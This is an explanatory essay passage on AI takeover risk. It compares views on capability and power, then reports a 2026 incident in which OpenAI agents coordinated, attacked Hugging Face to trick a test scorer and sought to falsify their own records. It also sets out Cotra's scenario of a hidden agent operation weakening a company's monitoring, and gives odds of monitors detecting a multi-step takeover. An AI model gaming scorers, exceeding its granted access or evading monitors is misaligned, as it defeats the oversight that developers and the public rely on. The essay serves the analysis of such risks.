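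An uncertain future would also make the defenders' plans less reliable. An AI could pursue a long-term goal without a detailed long-term plan by adjusting as events unfolded. Money and computers are useful in almost any future, so it could start by acquiring them. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay added that an AI would need to find only one long-term strategy that worked.

Barak and Edelman's argument also doesn't fully answer Karnofsky, because the AIs he describes could win through numbers without planning any better than people do. The defenders' AI tools might offset those numbers, but only if the tools kept working for the defenders.

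### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "superintelligence" conflates capability and power, and they propose replacing it with those two separate concepts (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Roughly, a system's capability is how well it can do things, and its power is how much it can change the world around it.

According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that people and organisations will keep most of the control, and that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. A summary of *AI as Normal Technology* lists some methods for doing this, including monitoring AI systems, giving each one only the access its job requires, and building in automatic cut-offs.

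The distinction between capability and power is useful because people can still decide how much control to give a capable AI. An AI does not need control of a bank account or a weapon to be an excellent programmer. However, companies have strong commercial reasons to give AI more control, since a system that has to wait for permission works more slowly. An AI that is good at hacking can also gain power without anyone's permission.

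### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents gained access that nobody had granted them. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to work separately on computer security tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them.

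Nobody had told the agents to cooperate, but within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 of them were exchanging messages. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of their work to still more agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. This is direct evidence for Karnofsky's premise that AIs might work together, and it comes from systems that are far from godlike.

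The attack also fits badly with Barak and Edelman's example of an AI trained on one task at a time, which they argued would not accept a low score on one task to earn higher scores later. The agents that risked failure were sacrificing their own scores for a larger project. The argument might still be right about AI with short-term training, because these agents may have been trained differently. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that the main model involved was an unreleased, "highly-persistent" OpenAI model.

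The attack is much weaker evidence that AIs would unite against humanity. The agents had a common interest because they all expected the same scorer to judge them. They looked for ways to falsify their own records, but Greenblatt says they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, which suggests they still depended on computers they did not control.

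METR did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and it had to rely on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, for much of the analysis. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants such investigations to find out whether the agents involved in the incident would have done anything worse under other circumstances.

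Cotra, who also took part in the investigation, is more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. Such an operation could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. It might eventually control the company's AI research at a time when governments and armies depend on that company's models.

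Some readers asked how the agents would get from there to controlling the world, and doubted that most of the obvious routes would be available within six months. Cotra's figure is an impression, since nobody knows how hard the remaining steps would be. Her scenario never requires godlike AI, but it does require people to keep supplying computers and trusting the results while the hidden operation grows.

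### What a tenfold speed-up would do

People would find it harder to notice and stop such an operation if AI were improving very quickly. Ord warned that a steady tenfold speed-up would be dangerous even without an intelligence explosion. If a government took two years to pass a law, AI would make as much progress in that time as it would have made in 20 years at the old pace. Safety research could also fall behind unless it sped up by as much.

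The jumps between models could also become larger. Companies might then go from a harmless model to a very dangerous one without first learning from a moderately dangerous one. The gap between competitors would also widen, because a laboratory three months behind the leader would be behind by two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The leader, or its AI, might then have a decisive strategic advantage while still far from godlike.

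### Planning for bounded or unstoppable AI

If a hostile AI has limits, people can exploit them. Suppose a takeover requires ten steps, and monitors have a 10% chance of noticing each one, independently of the others. The AI would complete all ten unnoticed about 35% of the time. If better monitoring raised the chance of noticing each step to 30%, the AI would succeed only about 3% of the time. A godlike AI would never be noticed, so better monitoring would make no difference.

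A 3% chance of success is still dangerous if AIs can keep trying, because the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 95%. People therefore have to act on what monitoring finds, for example by shutting down the system and fixing whatever made the attempt possible. Pauses like those in 2026 give them more time to do this, and limits on an AI's access to money and computers make each step harder for it.

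Other AIs could also help. Bales points out that people would fight back with the AIs they still controlled, and might form alliances with some AIs against others. The risk of retaliation could make peaceful trade more attractive to an AI than force. Barak and Edelman recommend using AI tools to make important software much more secure. This would also protect people against human criminals, so it would be worth doing even if no AI ever attempted a takeover.

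None of these measures would stop a godlike AI. The only protection would be to avoid building it, or to make sure its goals were safe before running it for the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international ban on developing superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to stay in control, would rather make society more resilient. They worry that restricting AI to a few organisations would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

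People who prepare only for a godlike AI could neglect defences that would work against a weaker one, which would probably come first. Preparing only for AI with today's limits is also risky, because defences that stop one model may fail against the next. A laboratory that relies on monitoring and restricted access therefore needs to test these defences against each new model before giving the model more freedom, and to decide in advance what result would make the laboratory stop.
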